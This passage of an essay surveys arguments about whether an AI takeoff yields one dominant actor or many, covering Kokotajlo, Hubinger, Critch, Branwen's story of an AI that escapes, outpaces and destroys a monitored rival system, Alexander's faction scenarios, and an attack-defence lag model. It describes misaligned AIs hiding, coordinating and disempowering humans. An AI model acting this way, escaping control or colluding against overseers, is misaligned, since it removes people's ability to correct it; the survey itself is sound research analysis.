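Christiano's prediction is about world output and doesn't mention the number of projects, so anyone who infers from it that nobody will win needs further premises. Kokotajlo set out the reasoning he kept hearing in his 2019 essay for AI Impacts:

1. Sudden jumps in technology are rare, so progress will be continuous.
2. One project is very unlikely to produce more innovations than the rest of the world combined.
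3. Trade and theft will spread innovations, so several rivals will be only slightly behind the leader.
4. Those rivals can form coalitions that outweigh the leader's small advantage.
5. Nobody will gain a decisive strategic advantage.

For the sake of argument, Kokotajlo accepted Christiano's slogan that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He still estimated at least a 30% chance that a single project or AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage. He thought a well-meaning project might decline to use it for conquest and instead help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AGI projects.

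His first piece of evidence uses Elo ratings, which chess federations use to rank players. The difference between two ratings, *D*, gives the stronger player's expected score:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}.$$

In the Elo rating system, a player with a 400-point advantage scores about 91%, and one with a 300-point advantage about 85%. Kokotajlo applied the scale to war, guessing that Germany in 1939 was about 400 points above Poland, and that the Axis powers in 1941 were about 300 points below the rest of the world combined. He thought that if all of Germany had travelled from 1939 back to 1910, it would have been about 400 points above the entire world of that year. He claimed that on several occasions in the last 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the whole world of thirty years earlier.

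Kokotajlo's examples come mostly from weapons and empires. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete within about ten years, and a single ship of a new type could sometimes defeat a fleet of older ones. A fighter pilot facing aircraft thirty years older would be able to keep shooting them down until the ammunition ran out. A few technologically advanced countries also divided most of the world among themselves, and the main obstacle to any one of them taking all of it was resistance from the others.

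If a lead of thirty years' progress was once enough to win, a three-year lead should be enough when progress is 10 times faster, and a lead of 0.3 years, or less than four months, when it is 100 times faster. A continuous takeoff would still have a single winner if one project could get that far ahead.

Winning battles against older weapons is easier than dominating a country. The United States invaded Afghanistan in 2001 against opponents whose heavy weapons came mostly from a war that had ended in 1989. It overthrew the government within about two months, but the same opponents were back in power when it left twenty years later. The Germany of 1939, transported to 1910, would also have needed far more fuel than the world could supply. Kokotajlo thought it could have seized western Europe before its economy collapsed, and then reorganised. That is plausible, but the result would then depend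 on supplies as well as technology.

A country that is thirty years ahead also differs from a country with only one company that far ahead. A German aircraft manufacturer of 1939, sent back to 1910 without the rest of Germany, would have had excellent designs but hardly anyone to supply the parts. An AI company might overcome this more easily if its technology could design its own supply chain, but that would also take time. Kokotajlo's conversion assumes that everything relevant speeds up equally. If research becomes 10 times faster but factories take as long to build as before, a three-year lead in research provides thirty years' worth of ideas but only three years to turn them into weapons.

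### Hoarded innovations

Kokotajlo still had to explain how one project could get so far ahead without innovating faster than everyone else combined. He proposed a toy model in which several projects discover innovations at different rates and either publish or hoard them. Each project can use all published innovations, plus its own hoard.

In an invented example, the public pool starts with 100 ideas, project A has hoarded 10 more, and project B has hoarded 5. Each year A adds 5 ideas to its hoard, B adds 4, and the rest of the world publishes 32.

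| Years elapsed | Public ideas | Ideas A can use | Ideas B can use | A's lead in ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 110 | 105 | 5 |
| 1 | 132 | 147 | 141 | 6 |
| 3 | 196 | 221 | 213 | 8 |

Project A makes only 12% of the discoveries, but it can use more ideas than anyone else, and its lead over B grows. If having more ideas also helped a project discover faster, the lead would grow more quickly. So project A pulls ahead even though the second premise in the list above is true of it.

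The model assumes that hoarding works. Kokotajlo considered three ways it might fail: leaks, spies, and the need to earn money by selling products that others can copy.

Kokotajlo argued that leaks and successful spying would become only slightly more frequent even if research became 10 to 100 times faster, because secrets would still depend on people and institutions that had not changed much. To take an invented example, if a project loses an important secret once every two years on average, and losses are independent, its chance of losing none is about 86% over 0.3 years, 22% over three years, and almost zero over thirty. Hoarding could therefore be easier in a short takeoff than in the Industrial Revolution, when spies and entrepreneurs smuggled early industrial technology out of Britain despite its efforts to stop them. An economy also leaks more than a laboratory because many more people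 know how things work. Kokotajlo was unsure about all this, since AI might help spies more than guards. Even so, a thief would need time to understand stolen code, and a delay of even a few months would matter if the leader needed only a few months.

Kokotajlo pointed out that AI companies often go years without a profit. He said DeepMind had never made one and was costing its parent company about a billion dollars a year. He thought a leading project could rely on money from investors or government for about five years while keeping its discoveries to itself.

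Christiano replied that patience would cost much more in a booming economy. If a secretive project spends a steady $10 billion a year, while a rival starts with $5 billion, sells everything it makes and doubles its budget annually, the rival will be spending $40 billion a year after three years. An investor rich enough to fund the leading project at the start of the boom might be unable to afford it by the end.

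This is a serious objection to a company that refuses to sell anything, but a company can sell the use of its technology without revealing how it works, as search engines do. A government could instead tax a growing economy to fund a secret project, whose budget would then grow with the economy. Both possibilities make hoarding more plausible than it looks in Christiano's comparison, and the second makes a state a more likely winner than a company.

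Kokotajlo also considered coalitions. During the Industrial Revolution, countries could have united to deny their own technology to a leader that kept its secrets. He thought an alliance to share AI research would be harder to organise than a trade embargo, because he believed research depends on a few talented people talking face to face. A coalition large enough to contain most of the world's researchers would also leak to the leader more easily than the leader would leak to it. But if research depends mainly on chips and energy, talented people matter less and a coalition could outspend the leader.

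Kokotajlo added that a successful coalition would be a project with a decisive strategic advantage. That is correct by his definition, but it changes what the argument proves. People who expect coalitions to stop one laboratory from dominating will not mind much if an alliance of most of the world could dominate that laboratory.

Kokotajlo ended with a scenario in which the leading companies "go quiet" and stop publishing. The leader starts a year ahead, and leaks and sales narrow the gap to six months. He said that six months would by then be equivalent to 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. But Christiano's slogan allowed for change 10 to 100 times faster than the Industrial Revolution, which makes six months equivalent to 5 to 50 years. Even before Kokotajlo found a deeper problem, the scenario needed change at least 60 times faster to reach his thirty-year threshold.

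### Why the calendar lead shrinks

In January 2021 Kokotajlo published *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage). He had found a mistake in his original essay that, as far as he could tell, none of his critics had noticed, and he recommended leaving the essay out of a collection of the year's best work.

He mistakenly treated a lead in hoarded ideas as a lead in calendar time. A project with more ideas makes faster progress, so its lead in ideas tends to grow. But when everybody innovates 10 times faster, the same lead in ideas amounts to only a tenth as much time.

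Kokotajlo compared the projects to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. This represents the case where every project keeps all its discoveries to itself. If 90% of the leading car's acceleration instead comes from a strong wind that pushes both cars equally, the distance still grows slightly, but the gap in seconds shrinks dramatically. The wind stands for public research. If the leading project makes only 10% of its new discoveries itself, most of what speeds it up also speeds up its rivals.

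In this second illustration, the world publishes 10 ideas a year and the leader has hoarded 30, so a rival that uses only public ideas is three years behind. The pace then rises tenfold, and the leader now discovers about 11 ideas of its own for every 100 it gets from the public pool.

| | Public ideas per year | Leader's hoard | Calendar lead | Lead needed, by Kokotajlo's conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
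| Before the speedup | 10 | 30 | 3 years | 30 years |
| Just after it | 100 | 30 | 0.3 years | 3 years |
| Three years later | 100 | 63 | 0.63 years | 3 years |

The leader's hoard more than doubles, but its calendar lead falls from three years to less than eight months. Kokotajlo originally compared the three years in the first row with the three years needed in the second.

A reader of the *Review* asked whether domination should depend on a lead in ideas rather than in time, which would seem to make the shrinking calendar lead irrelevant. Kokotajlo answered that it might, and admitted that his model was "a bit janky". In the illustration, however, both measures give the same result, because thirty years at the old pace and three years at the new one both produce 300 ideas, and the leader starts with 30.

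To get from 30 to 300 in three years, the leader would have to make 90 discoveries a year while the rest of the world publishes 100. This nearly restores the objection Kokotajlo had set out to refute, that a winner must out-innovate everyone else combined. If the pace rose a hundredfold instead of tenfold, the leader could collect the other 270 ideas in about two and a half years, even if it made only a tenth of its discoveries in-house. But the world would publish more than 2,400 ideas in that time, and it is doubtful that 300 secret ideas would still be decisive. Kokotajlo judged that keeping a three-year lead throughout such a takeoff is almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one would have been in the 20th century.

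He had drawn up a table of factors that might shorten or lengthen a lead and had concluded that, if anything, leads would lengthen. The correction adds a large item to the left-hand column:

| May shorten the lead | May lengthen the lead |
|---|---|
| A project that doesn't sell its innovations loses income and may fall behind those that do | Only the leader can use the innovations it hoards |
| Spies, hackers, leaks and staff who defect | Large companies can slow competitors down, for example by lobbying for rules that keep newcomers out |
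| General progress speeds up, so a given lead in ideas is worth less time (added in the review) | The known leader attracts talent and investment more easily |
| | More users may provide more data, which improves the product and attracts more users |

The items on the right would now have to be very strong to keep the calendar lead from shrinking, and some could be. For example, an AI project with exclusive access to the best automated researchers might produce far more than a tenth of its progress itself.

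### What survives

Kokotajlo still believed that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years during such a takeoff would probably be decisive, and that leads of this size are fairly common in technology. He gave up the claim that a project had a reasonable chance of keeping such a lead. When a reader suggested that the essay's main point still stood, he agreed that a gradual takeoff could produce a decisive strategic advantage, but said the corrected argument supported nearly the opposite conclusion, since the more widely progress is distributed, the harder it is for anyone to keep a lead.

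An exception is a takeoff in which progress is gradual but concentrated. Kokotajlo thought it would probably be enough for one corporation to do 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years, though he did not derive this figure from his model. In the illustration with a tenfold speedup, a company that made 30 of every 100 discoveries, with the other 70 public, would take nine years to hoard 300 discoveries, or less than one year if the speedup were a hundredfold.

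Bostrom's comparison of the lead with the length of the takeoff therefore still matters, even if the takeoff is perfectly continuous. *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, a later attempt to model takeoff, estimates the time from AI that could readily do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them. It gives about a 10% chance that this takes less than three months, 25% for less than a year and 50% for less than three years, provided that AGI arrives by 2100. If a rival made the same transition a year after the leading project, the leader would have about a one-in-four chance of finishing before the rival started.

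Christiano had also conceded more than Kokotajlo expected, agreeing that a major world power might pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily, and that this could happen over shorter periods as progress accelerated. He had doubts about smaller entities, such as companies. Kokotajlo replied that small groups often gain control of large ones. He imagined that a corporation's own AIs would take it over, and that the corporation would then take over the American government through lobbying and activism enhanced by its technology, "and maybe some skullduggery", rather than by fighting the American army. In this scenario, the company's lead over other companies matters less than its skill at persuading the people who command the army.

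By the time of the review, Kokotajlo was thinking less about when one faction could conquer the rest and more about when people would lose their chance to prevent a bad outcome. He now found it most plausible that powerful AI systems throughout the economy would join together and overthrow human control, which he likened to a coup. No AI would need a decisive strategic advantage beforehand, because the coalition would gain one by forming.

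### Whether the rivals would be alike

Such a coalition would be easier to form if its members had similar goals. In 2020 Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, argued that they probably would have similar goals. He called a takeoff homogeneous if its AIs are alike, especially in how well their goals match what their developers intended. A takeoff could be gradual, include many independent organisations and still be homogeneous.

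Hubinger's main reason was the cost of training. Training an advanced AI takes far more computing power than running it, so its developer could afford to run many copies, and other organisations would find it cheaper to rent or buy the first system than to train their own. A government that refused to depend on a foreign system would probably still copy the method that had already worked, because a failed training run would be expensive. Developers would also use the first system to help build the next, which might inherit its goals. By the time smaller and more reckless groups could afford to train something different, their systems would be too weak to matter.

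If Hubinger is right, we can infer little about the number of sides from the number of projects. In a homogeneous takeoff, the AIs are either nearly all well-behaved or nearly all misaligned, which undermines the common hope that well-behaved AIs will keep misaligned ones in check. Misaligned AIs might also wait until they can all act together, so people would get no early warning from a single AI that rebelled too soon. Hubinger concluded that the first advanced system is critical even in a gradual takeoff, because later systems would share its faults.

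Critics answered that AIs can share a design without sharing goals. Developers usually train a general model and then fine-tune it, adjusting it for particular customers and tasks, which may change each version's goals. Hubinger thought fine-tuning would matter less as models became more general, since it would only specify which task a capable system should perform. His view assumes that the system's deeper goals are fixed before fine-tuning begins.

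AIs with identical goals can still come into conflict if those goals refer to the agent that holds them. For example, two copies of an AI at rival companies have opposing interests if each wants "my company to succeed". People are also very alike, and they still fight wars. Similarity should make it easier for AIs to predict each other, which helps with the bargaining problems between unequal machines but doesn't remove them.

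### Losing to nobody in particular

In 2021, Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, described a different danger, in which people lose control even though no AI wins and the AIs never conspire.

The scenario begins with software that automates management. Companies that use it make decisions and negotiate faster, so they outcompete companies that wait for people. They increasingly trade with other automated companies, which can keep up with them. Software and robots later replace their remaining workers, who receive generous retirement packages. Together the companies form what Critch called a production web, which can run without outside inputs.

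At first people benefit from cheap and plentiful goods, which makes it hard to show a court that the companies are doing harm. Board members cannot tell whether the companies still serve people or merely keep them content. By the time people are sure something is wrong, they depend on the companies for basic needs and cannot shut them down. The companies keep expanding production and use up resources that people need and machines do not, such as drinking water and eventually the oxygen in the air.

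Critch stressed that removing one company would not stop the process, because another would take over its business. To see how competition could drive this process, suppose fully automated companies start with 5% of the economy and grow by 30% a year, while companies with human managers grow by 10%. The automated companies have 22% of the economy after ten years, 60% after twenty and 89% after thirty. This doesn't require any automated company to have a lead over the others or to attack human-run companies.

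Christiano, who gave the main reply, thought the scenario depended on AIs that do not do what their owners want. The production web's shareholders are people who need oxygen, so AIs loyal to them would warn them of the danger and help them stop it. A company wouldn't have to give up its competitive advantage, since it could keep growing as fast as the others and spend its wealth on what its owners valued. Christiano therefore prioritized making each AI serve its owner faithfully, which he thought would also remove most of the danger from competition.

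This is a good answer to the part of Critch's story in which shareholders lose control of their companies. It is weaker where each owner gains from something that harms everyone. Imagine a thousand owners, each with a company that can earn an extra $10 million by causing $20 million in pollution damage, spread evenly among them. Each owner bears only $20,000 of the damage from her own company, so a loyal AI may advise her to pollute. If they all pollute, each earns $10 million and loses $20 million. They would all prefer a ban, and loyal AIs could help them negotiate and enforce one. But the ban has to cover every company and take effect before the damage becomes irreversible, and people who own no shares in the production web may have little say in its terms.

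## One runaway system or many AI factions: stories of 2022 and 2023

In *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022), a story by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen, one AI takes over the world in about a month. Branwen presented this as a sudden takeoff that needs only the kinds of neural network and effects of scale that researchers already knew. Scott Alexander's *Tales of Takeover in CCF-World* (2023) is a set of short scenarios in which progress is gradual and there are millions of AIs. Both writers drew on real machine-learning research but made different assumptions about the rivals an AI would face.

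### A small experiment overtakes a giant

Branwen divides the story by elapsed time, with headings from one second to one century, but the last three, from one year onwards, have no text. A researcher at a large technology company starts an overnight experiment to satisfy a hostile reviewer. After an earlier accident, an international agreement required a month's notice and review by an ethics board for large training runs. The researcher can't wait that long, so he keeps his experiment just small enough to avoid the rules.

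Most such experiments fail, but this one happens to make a slightly better choice than usual, and the advantage compounds. The system forms a concept of itself as an agent in a world. Its training text includes an old web page about an evil AI called Clippy, and it gives a tiny probability to being Clippy. Clippy would seize the computers that set its reward, and the payoff would be so large that even a tiny probability makes seizing them attractive. Each step the system takes toward doing so is further evidence that it is Clippy, so the belief strengthens itself. The system then escapes onto the Internet.

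The escaped AI must choose between hiding for years and growing as fast as it can. Hiding is better if nobody has noticed the escape, but if somebody has, a single copy on a single computer will not survive the hunt. The AI chooses to grow fast, although the researcher is in fact still asleep. It rushes because it fears being weaker later, so Powell's logic of shifting power applies even without a rival superintelligence.

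Within a week the AI has stolen money, rented computers, taken over about a billion badly protected devices and set security researchers against each other online. It has then used about 100,000 times as much computing power as the original experiment, and 1,000 times as much as the largest AI project before it. The largest projects in the story double in size every eighteen months, so in a week the AI has gone from ten years behind the largest project (a hundred times smaller) to fifteen years ahead (a thousand times larger). Real training runs have grown faster than those in Branwen's story, doubling about every six months since the early 2010s, according to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper on pacing AI development. At that rate, the AI would go from about three years behind to five years ahead.

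The largest project is LevAIthan, a national laboratory's AI. For safety, its builders made it from many sub-models, each less capable than a person, which exchange messages that people can read. They also swap in humans and frozen models at random so that the sub-models cannot pass secrets to each other. LevAIthan detects the attack within a day and tells its operators to press the emergency button. The operators don't have the authority to press it, and they rerun the analysis in case of a false alarm. During the second run, the escaped AI destroys LevAIthan with hijacked drones.

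This is an extreme version of Vinge's claim that strict safety rules make a machine less capable. LevAIthan starts with far more computing power and the right answer, but every conclusion has to wait for human auditors. If its operators had been free to act on the first warning, the story might have ended that Monday. The other defenders are even slower. When they shut down much of the Internet on Thursday, law-abiding companies go offline, the AI's copies mostly stay connected, and some governments treat the shutdown as an act of war. Meanwhile, the AI trains a much larger successor, and after that nobody can stop it.

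Branwen never explains why the copies stay united. Good had noticed that a selfish machine might hesitate to design its own replacement. Branwen's AI wants only to raise its own reward, which is about as selfish as a machine can be, yet it readily trains its successor from scratch and hands over to it. If each copy cares only about its own reward, the copies have a reason to cooperate while humans can still switch them off, but they may have none afterwards.

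Branwen's AI also can't rule out rivals elsewhere in space. Alexander's 9-tsiak surrendered in advance because of the same doubt, but Branwen's AI launches the world's remaining missiles, apparently to get into space before anyone else arrives.

### Whether it would have been alone

One critic went through the plot step by step and found that it repeatedly made the mistake of imagining a world with a single actor. If a general AI can find a serious flaw in widely used software, specialised AIs of similar size should have found it long before, and someone would already have fixed the flaw or taken control of the vulnerable computers. The critic applied the same reasoning to the stolen money and to the manipulation of people online, on which the largest companies already spend heavily. With thousands of competing systems, the world would approach each new danger slowly, and defenders would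 learn from every attack.

A reader replied that general models often beat specialised ones. OpenAI's 2019 language model GPT-2, for example, set records on many language tasks, beating systems built only for those tasks. Many users can also share the cost of a general model. If a hundred industries can each afford $10 million for training, they can buy a hundred specialised models or one general model that costs $1 billion. Even if a specialised model performs as well as a general one ten times its size, the $1 billion model is ten times larger than it needs to be to match any of them.

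The critic answered that developers of self-driving cars and protein-folding software still train on data from their own fields. Both sides agreed that a specialised model would beat a general one of equal size. They disagreed about whether the first large general model would face hundreds of specialised models as big as itself or be far larger than anything else.

The reader conceded that Branwen's version, in which one engineer trains the winning system, is somewhat implausible and would need regulation to have held back larger models. Branwen's story includes such regulation, but it also includes LevAIthan, which is a hundred times larger than the experiment. An AI that starts so far behind can't win by being larger, so it needs luck and a slow opponent. The reply's cost argument would apply much better to a story in which LevAIthan itself ran away.

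Another reader objected to the critic's picture of computer security. Some firms find flaws and sell them to governments, which keep them secret, so competition between attackers leaves many flaws open. An AI that can exploit a flaw may not be able to repair it as easily. This makes the theft of computers more plausible than the critic allowed, but it does less to explain how the AI spends hundreds of millions of stolen dollars in two days without a bank or cloud company stopping it.

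Even if the critic is right about competition, that competition may not protect people. Rival companies pay taxes that fund the same army, and rival AIs might likewise cooperate to remove humans because they see them as a common threat. Alexander's scenarios begin from that possibility.

### Davidson's three-year takeoff

The "CCF" in Alexander's title stands for "compute-centric framework", a forecast by Tom Davidson of the foundation Open Philanthropy. Alexander's summary of the forecast, *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, contrasts Open Philanthropy's researchers, who expected a gradual, multipolar rise of AI, with Yudkowsky's institute, which expected a sudden rise with one winner.

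Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, measures AI progress by the "effective compute" in the world's largest training run:

$$\text{effective compute} = \text{software quality} \times \text{computation per dollar} \times \text{dollars spent}.$$

Software quality doubles when better algorithms let a developer get the same result with half the computation. Davidson guesses that AI able to do all cognitive tasks needs about 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them, though he considers anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible. He then estimates how long that increase would take.

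| What the estimate includes | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|
| Human investment only, in a simple model | 8 years |
| Human investment only, with more bottlenecks | 12 years |
| AI also speeds up research and economic growth | 5 years |
| As above, allowing for uncertainty about every input (median) | 3 years |

Superintelligence would follow within another year, because AI workers would increase software research effort more than tenfold. By one rough calculation, the computers that trained the first human-level AI could run 100 million copies of it on a tenth of their capacity, so a single training run could supply enough AI workers for a whole economy.

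Davidson's model doesn't cover completely new approaches to AI, which is where Yudkowsky's school expects surprises. It also follows only the largest training run, so it doesn't estimate how far behind the next project is. Alexander assumes that continuous progress keeps any single model from getting far ahead, but Kokotajlo's car example showed that this doesn't follow.

Davidson's numbers give the assumption some support at first. If effective compute grows 10,000-fold over three years, a project with a three-month lead has about 2.2 times as much as the project behind it. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) equates a thousandfold increase with one generation of models, such as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. By that measure, a three-month lead is only a ninth of a generation.

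This could change once AI does the research. Davidson and colleagues estimate that better software alone could raise effective compute about ten-trillion-fold before reaching physical limits, a gain of roughly four generations. If that took one year, a three-month lead would be worth one generation. The rough equality in Alexander's scenarios might therefore last through the takeoff and end during the following year.

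The number of factions also depends on what drives the acceleration. According to Davidson and colleagues, growth through software alone would concentrate power among the owners of AI chips and algorithms, most likely in the United States. If growth also needed better chips, firms in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would share that power. If it needed many more chip factories, countries with a strong industrial base, such as China, would matter more. The researchers estimate about a 50% chance that software alone would be enough for accelerating progress, leaving aside obstacles such as regulation. If software alone is not enough, a world of many comparable factions is more likely.

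Alexander also assumes that his AIs have jobs throughout the economy. Sarma and colleagues point out that the acceleration could happen inside laboratories before companies deploy the AI widely. Davidson gives about a 15% chance that AI will be able to disempower humanity before it adds even $3 trillion a year to the world economy, according to *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*. People would then have little experience of living alongside AIs when they faced those of a few laboratories.

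### Millions of AIs, a handful of contestants

In one of Alexander's hopeful cases, AIs with slightly wrong goals come to run most of the economy, but their goals vary so much that they find law and markets useful. They earn money legally, become richer than people, and share some form of government with them. People have little power but keep their legal rights. Kokotajlo, who worked at OpenAI at the time and helped with the scenarios, gave this sort of outcome only about a 5% chance.

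One reason for his pessimism is that there may be far fewer independent parties than AIs. Kokotajlo expected companies to train a base model and adapt it to different jobs. If they adapt it mainly by giving it instructions, its deepest values will probably come from the original training, so every copy will share them. Alexander thought that three to ten companies might be able to train such models. If the models were misaligned, each company's would probably have slightly different values, and the copies of each company's model would naturally form a faction against the copies of the others.

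Copies with the same values can act together much more easily than people can. An employee may take a bribe or join a competitor because she has interests of her own, but a copy that wants the same future as all the others gains nothing by betraying them, so a million such copies need no contracts or police among themselves. A copy may also accept deletion if that helps the others succeed.

If AIs form only a few factions, there is much less reason to keep human institutions. A million independent agents form about 500 billion pairs, any of which might end up in a dispute, so a general system of law and courts saves a lot of trouble. Five factions form only ten pairs and could manage with treaties. People, with their billions of conflicting aims, would have to negotiate with a few perfectly disciplined blocs.

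The argument is weaker if adapting a model changes its values. A company's missile-defence AI might disagree with its traffic-control AI, and people would have more and smaller factions to bargain with. Alexander asked whether anyone should encourage such variety. Kokotajlo thought it might help a little, but only if a long chain of assumptions held. If Hubinger was right that rival projects would copy the first successful AI, there might be fewer factions than companies. Researchers have since watched real AI agents cooperate, though agents can work together on a task without sharing lasting goals.

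Alexander also describes an amnesty in which a company or government promises to reward any misaligned AI that turns itself in, for example by giving a million paperclips to one that wants paperclips. Researchers could then ask it what it wants, find out what went wrong in training and recall other AIs of the same model. An AI that could conquer the world alone would refuse, but an early AI working under close supervision might accept.

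Suppose an AI has a 1% chance of getting everything it wants by staying hidden, and otherwise gets nothing. People promise it a reward for confessing that is worth 2% of everything it wants. It should confess only if it thinks they are more than 50% likely to keep their promise. Kokotajlo worried more about whether people would keep such promises than about whether the AIs would cooperate, because AIs have no legal rights and a frightened public might not tolerate a misaligned one living comfortably in a data centre. This is a commitment problem, because people would later gain by breaking their promise. He thought a trusted framework for such deals would be one of the most useful preparations.

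Company factions make the amnesty harder to design. If one copy's confession leads to a recall of the whole model, that copy gives up the whole faction's chance of success, so the reward has to be worth more than that chance. Such a reward is easiest to offer early on, before any faction has much hope of winning.

### People as a weaker faction

In Alexander's darker case, humans are like Native Americans among European powers. He gives three reasons why tribes in the United States still have land and rights although they lost their wars: moral objections to destroying them, the losses another fight would bring, and other groups' interest in protecting them.

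Moral objections would protect people only if some AIs cared about people. AIs with slightly wrong goals might care enough to leave people a small share, and a well-aligned faction might defend them. Europeans' growing moral concern for other human beings is weak evidence about how machines would feel. But if some AIs do care, their concern need not fade as they grow stronger, so this protection could last much longer than the other two.

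A weaker side is safe from attack while it can do more damage than the stronger side would gain. Modern tribes hold a small part of their country's wealth, so attacking them would gain little. Humanity, by contrast, would start with almost everything on Earth. Suppose that what people own is worth 10 units to the AIs, and that the AIs would lose 40 units in taking it by force. If the damage people can do halves every six months, conquest becomes worthwhile after a year. People might speed this up by giving AIs control of weapons to keep up with other countries.

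Davidson believes that AI able to replace all human cognitive work could very likely disempower humanity permanently if it wanted to. On his median forecast, what AIs could lose by fighting would therefore protect people for about three years after AI could do a fifth of that work. This protection might end without much warning, because the influence of misaligned AIs could jump when they first realise together that they can win.

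Coalitions are less predictable. If the American government took away the tribes' rights, other minorities might fear that they were next and resist together. European powers also needed Native allies against each other at times, as France did in the French and Indian War. People could be just as useful to rival AI factions of nearly equal strength. If two factions have 48 and 47 units of power and people have 5, either faction can win with human help. But if both factions double in strength every three months while people's power stays the same, the gap between the factions will exceed people's 5 units after about seven months.

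Human allies would also lose their value if the factions made peace. When France gave up its territory in Canada in 1763, Native nations around the Great Lakes could no longer play the French against the British. A treaty or value merger between AIs could leave people in the same position much faster.

A weak AI faction might still defend human rights to discourage the strong from attacking the weak. But AIs could agree on a rule that protects only AIs, much as European powers formed coalitions that excluded and enslaved Native people. Humans would be easy to exclude because they differ obviously from every AI. Humans would be safer if the factions depended on the same legal system they did, and if taking human property under that system made every weaker faction's property less secure. The fewer factions there are, the less they need such a system.

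Alexander doubted that people would stop building AIs when they saw the danger. A Native leader who was losing a civil war might offer Britain a foothold in return for soldiers, and his opponent would then need help from France. Everyone could see where this was leading, but no leader could safely refuse help alone. Two countries that rely on AI against each other could make the same series of sensible decisions.

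Alexander thought the whole struggle would probably fit into three or four years. More recent estimates are shorter. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that it would take 1.5 years to go from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually every cognitive task, according to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. That estimate assumes developers go at full speed, and it has a different starting point from Davidson's. European colonisation took centuries, and the United States made all Native Americans citizens only in 1924, a generation after the last major fighting. In a takeoff of a few years, people could not count on winning their rights back after a defeat, so they would need to secure them while the AIs still had something to gain from human cooperation.

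## A model of attack, defence and lag, 2023

LevAIthan, the giant AI in Branwen's story, defends itself too late and so loses to an attacker that began far smaller. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein modelled this kind of race in *The Polarity Problem*, a 2023 draft. They wanted to know how likely one AI, rather than several, is to shape the future.

The paper seems to have remained a draft. The Center for AI Safety's pages on Cameron Kirk-Giannini and Simon Goldstein list it without a journal, although both name the journal for another paper by the pair. A PhilArchive list of 13 works by Kirk-Giannini omits it. No later version that changes the model has been found.

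### Which side finishes first

The model has two AIs that plan ahead and seek power. The leader wants to stop anyone from interfering with its plans, so it prepares an attack as soon as it can. The follower expects this and prepares a defence. An attack permanently disempowers a rival that has no defence ready, and otherwise fails.

Takeoff has a narrower meaning here than elsewhere. It ends when an AI is acting on its own and can plan an attack or a defence, which may be before it is superintelligent. Let *T* be the length of takeoff, *L* the lag between the start of the leader's takeoff and the start of the follower's, *A* the time it takes to plan and carry out an attack, and *D* the time it takes to plan and carry out a defence. *T*, *A* and *D* are the same for both AIs. Counting from the start of the leader's takeoff, the timeline is:

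| Event | Time |
|---|---|
| Leader finishes takeoff | *T* |
| Leader can attack | *T* + *A* |
| Follower starts takeoff | *L* |
| Follower finishes takeoff | *L* + *T* |
| Follower's defence is ready | *L* + *T* + *D* |

The leader wins if its attack comes before the follower's defence:

$$T + A < L + T + D, \qquad\text{so}\qquad A < L + D.$$

Takeoff time cancels out because it delays both AIs equally. Suppose the lag is 30 days, an attack takes 40 and a defence takes 20. If takeoff lasts 100 days, the attack comes on day 140 and the defence on day 150. If takeoff lasts 1,000 days, they come on days 1,040 and 1,050. The leader wins by ten days in both cases. A follower that could defend itself as fast as the leader could attack would also lose, because it starts later.

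This conflicts with Bostrom's view that the length and shape of the takeoff help to determine the number of winners. In one of his examples, takeoff lasts a year, the leader is six months ahead, and the AI starts to contribute most of its own improvement after nine months, a point he calls the crossover. The leader becomes a strong superintelligence three months before the follower reaches the crossover, and Bostrom thought this would give it a decisive strategic advantage. In the lag model, the same leader wins only if it can attack within six months plus the follower's defence time, so its superior intelligence matters only if it shortens the attack.

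The speed of takeoff may therefore still matter indirectly. Suppose an attack takes 100 days, a defence takes 50 and the lag is 30. The follower survives because it needs only 80 days. If smarter machines attack and defend twice as fast but the lag stays the same, an attack takes 50 days and the follower needs 55, so the leader wins. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest limiting AIs' access to resources to slow both attack and defence. In their example, an attack takes 100 days, a defence takes 50 and the lag is 51, so the leader just wins. If scarcity makes attack and defence take 50% longer, the attack takes 150 days and the follower needs only 126, so it survives. This remedy works only if attacking takes longer than defending, because otherwise the leader wins at any speed.

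### Turning times into probabilities

Nobody knows how long the attack, the defence or the lag would be, so the draft gives two ways to handle the uncertainty. The simpler one uses only their order from shortest to longest. If the lag is longer than the attack, the leader strikes before the follower has finished takeoff. If the defence takes longer than the attack, the leader wins even without a lag. At least one of these conditions holds in four of the six possible orders.

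For their example, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine someone who is confident that the lag will be months, that attack and defence will each take days, and that a defence will take about half as long as an attack:

| Longest | Middle | Shortest | Probability | Does the leader win? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lag | Attack | Defence | 0.70 | Yes |
| Lag | Defence | Attack | 0.20 | Yes |
| Defence | Attack | Lag | 0.01 | Yes |
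| Defence | Lag | Attack | 0.01 | Yes |
| Attack | Lag | Defence | 0.04 | Perhaps |
| Attack | Defence | Lag | 0.04 | Perhaps |

The four cases in which the leader is certain to win add up to 0.92. This is a lower bound because the leader may also win when the attack takes longest. With a lag of 6 days, a 10-day attack succeeds if the defence takes 5 days, for a total of 11, but not if it takes 3.

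Of the 0.92, 0.91 comes from the assumption that the lag is longer than the attack, so the figure is not an estimate of how AI will develop. Someone who thinks an attack would need new factories or an army of drones, and take a year to prepare, could put most of the probability in the last two rows and get a bound close to zero.

The other method gives each time an average and a standard deviation, which measures how uncertain it is. If the three times are independent and normally distributed (the familiar bell curve), then so is the leader's margin, *L* + *D* − *A*. The chance that the margin is above zero is

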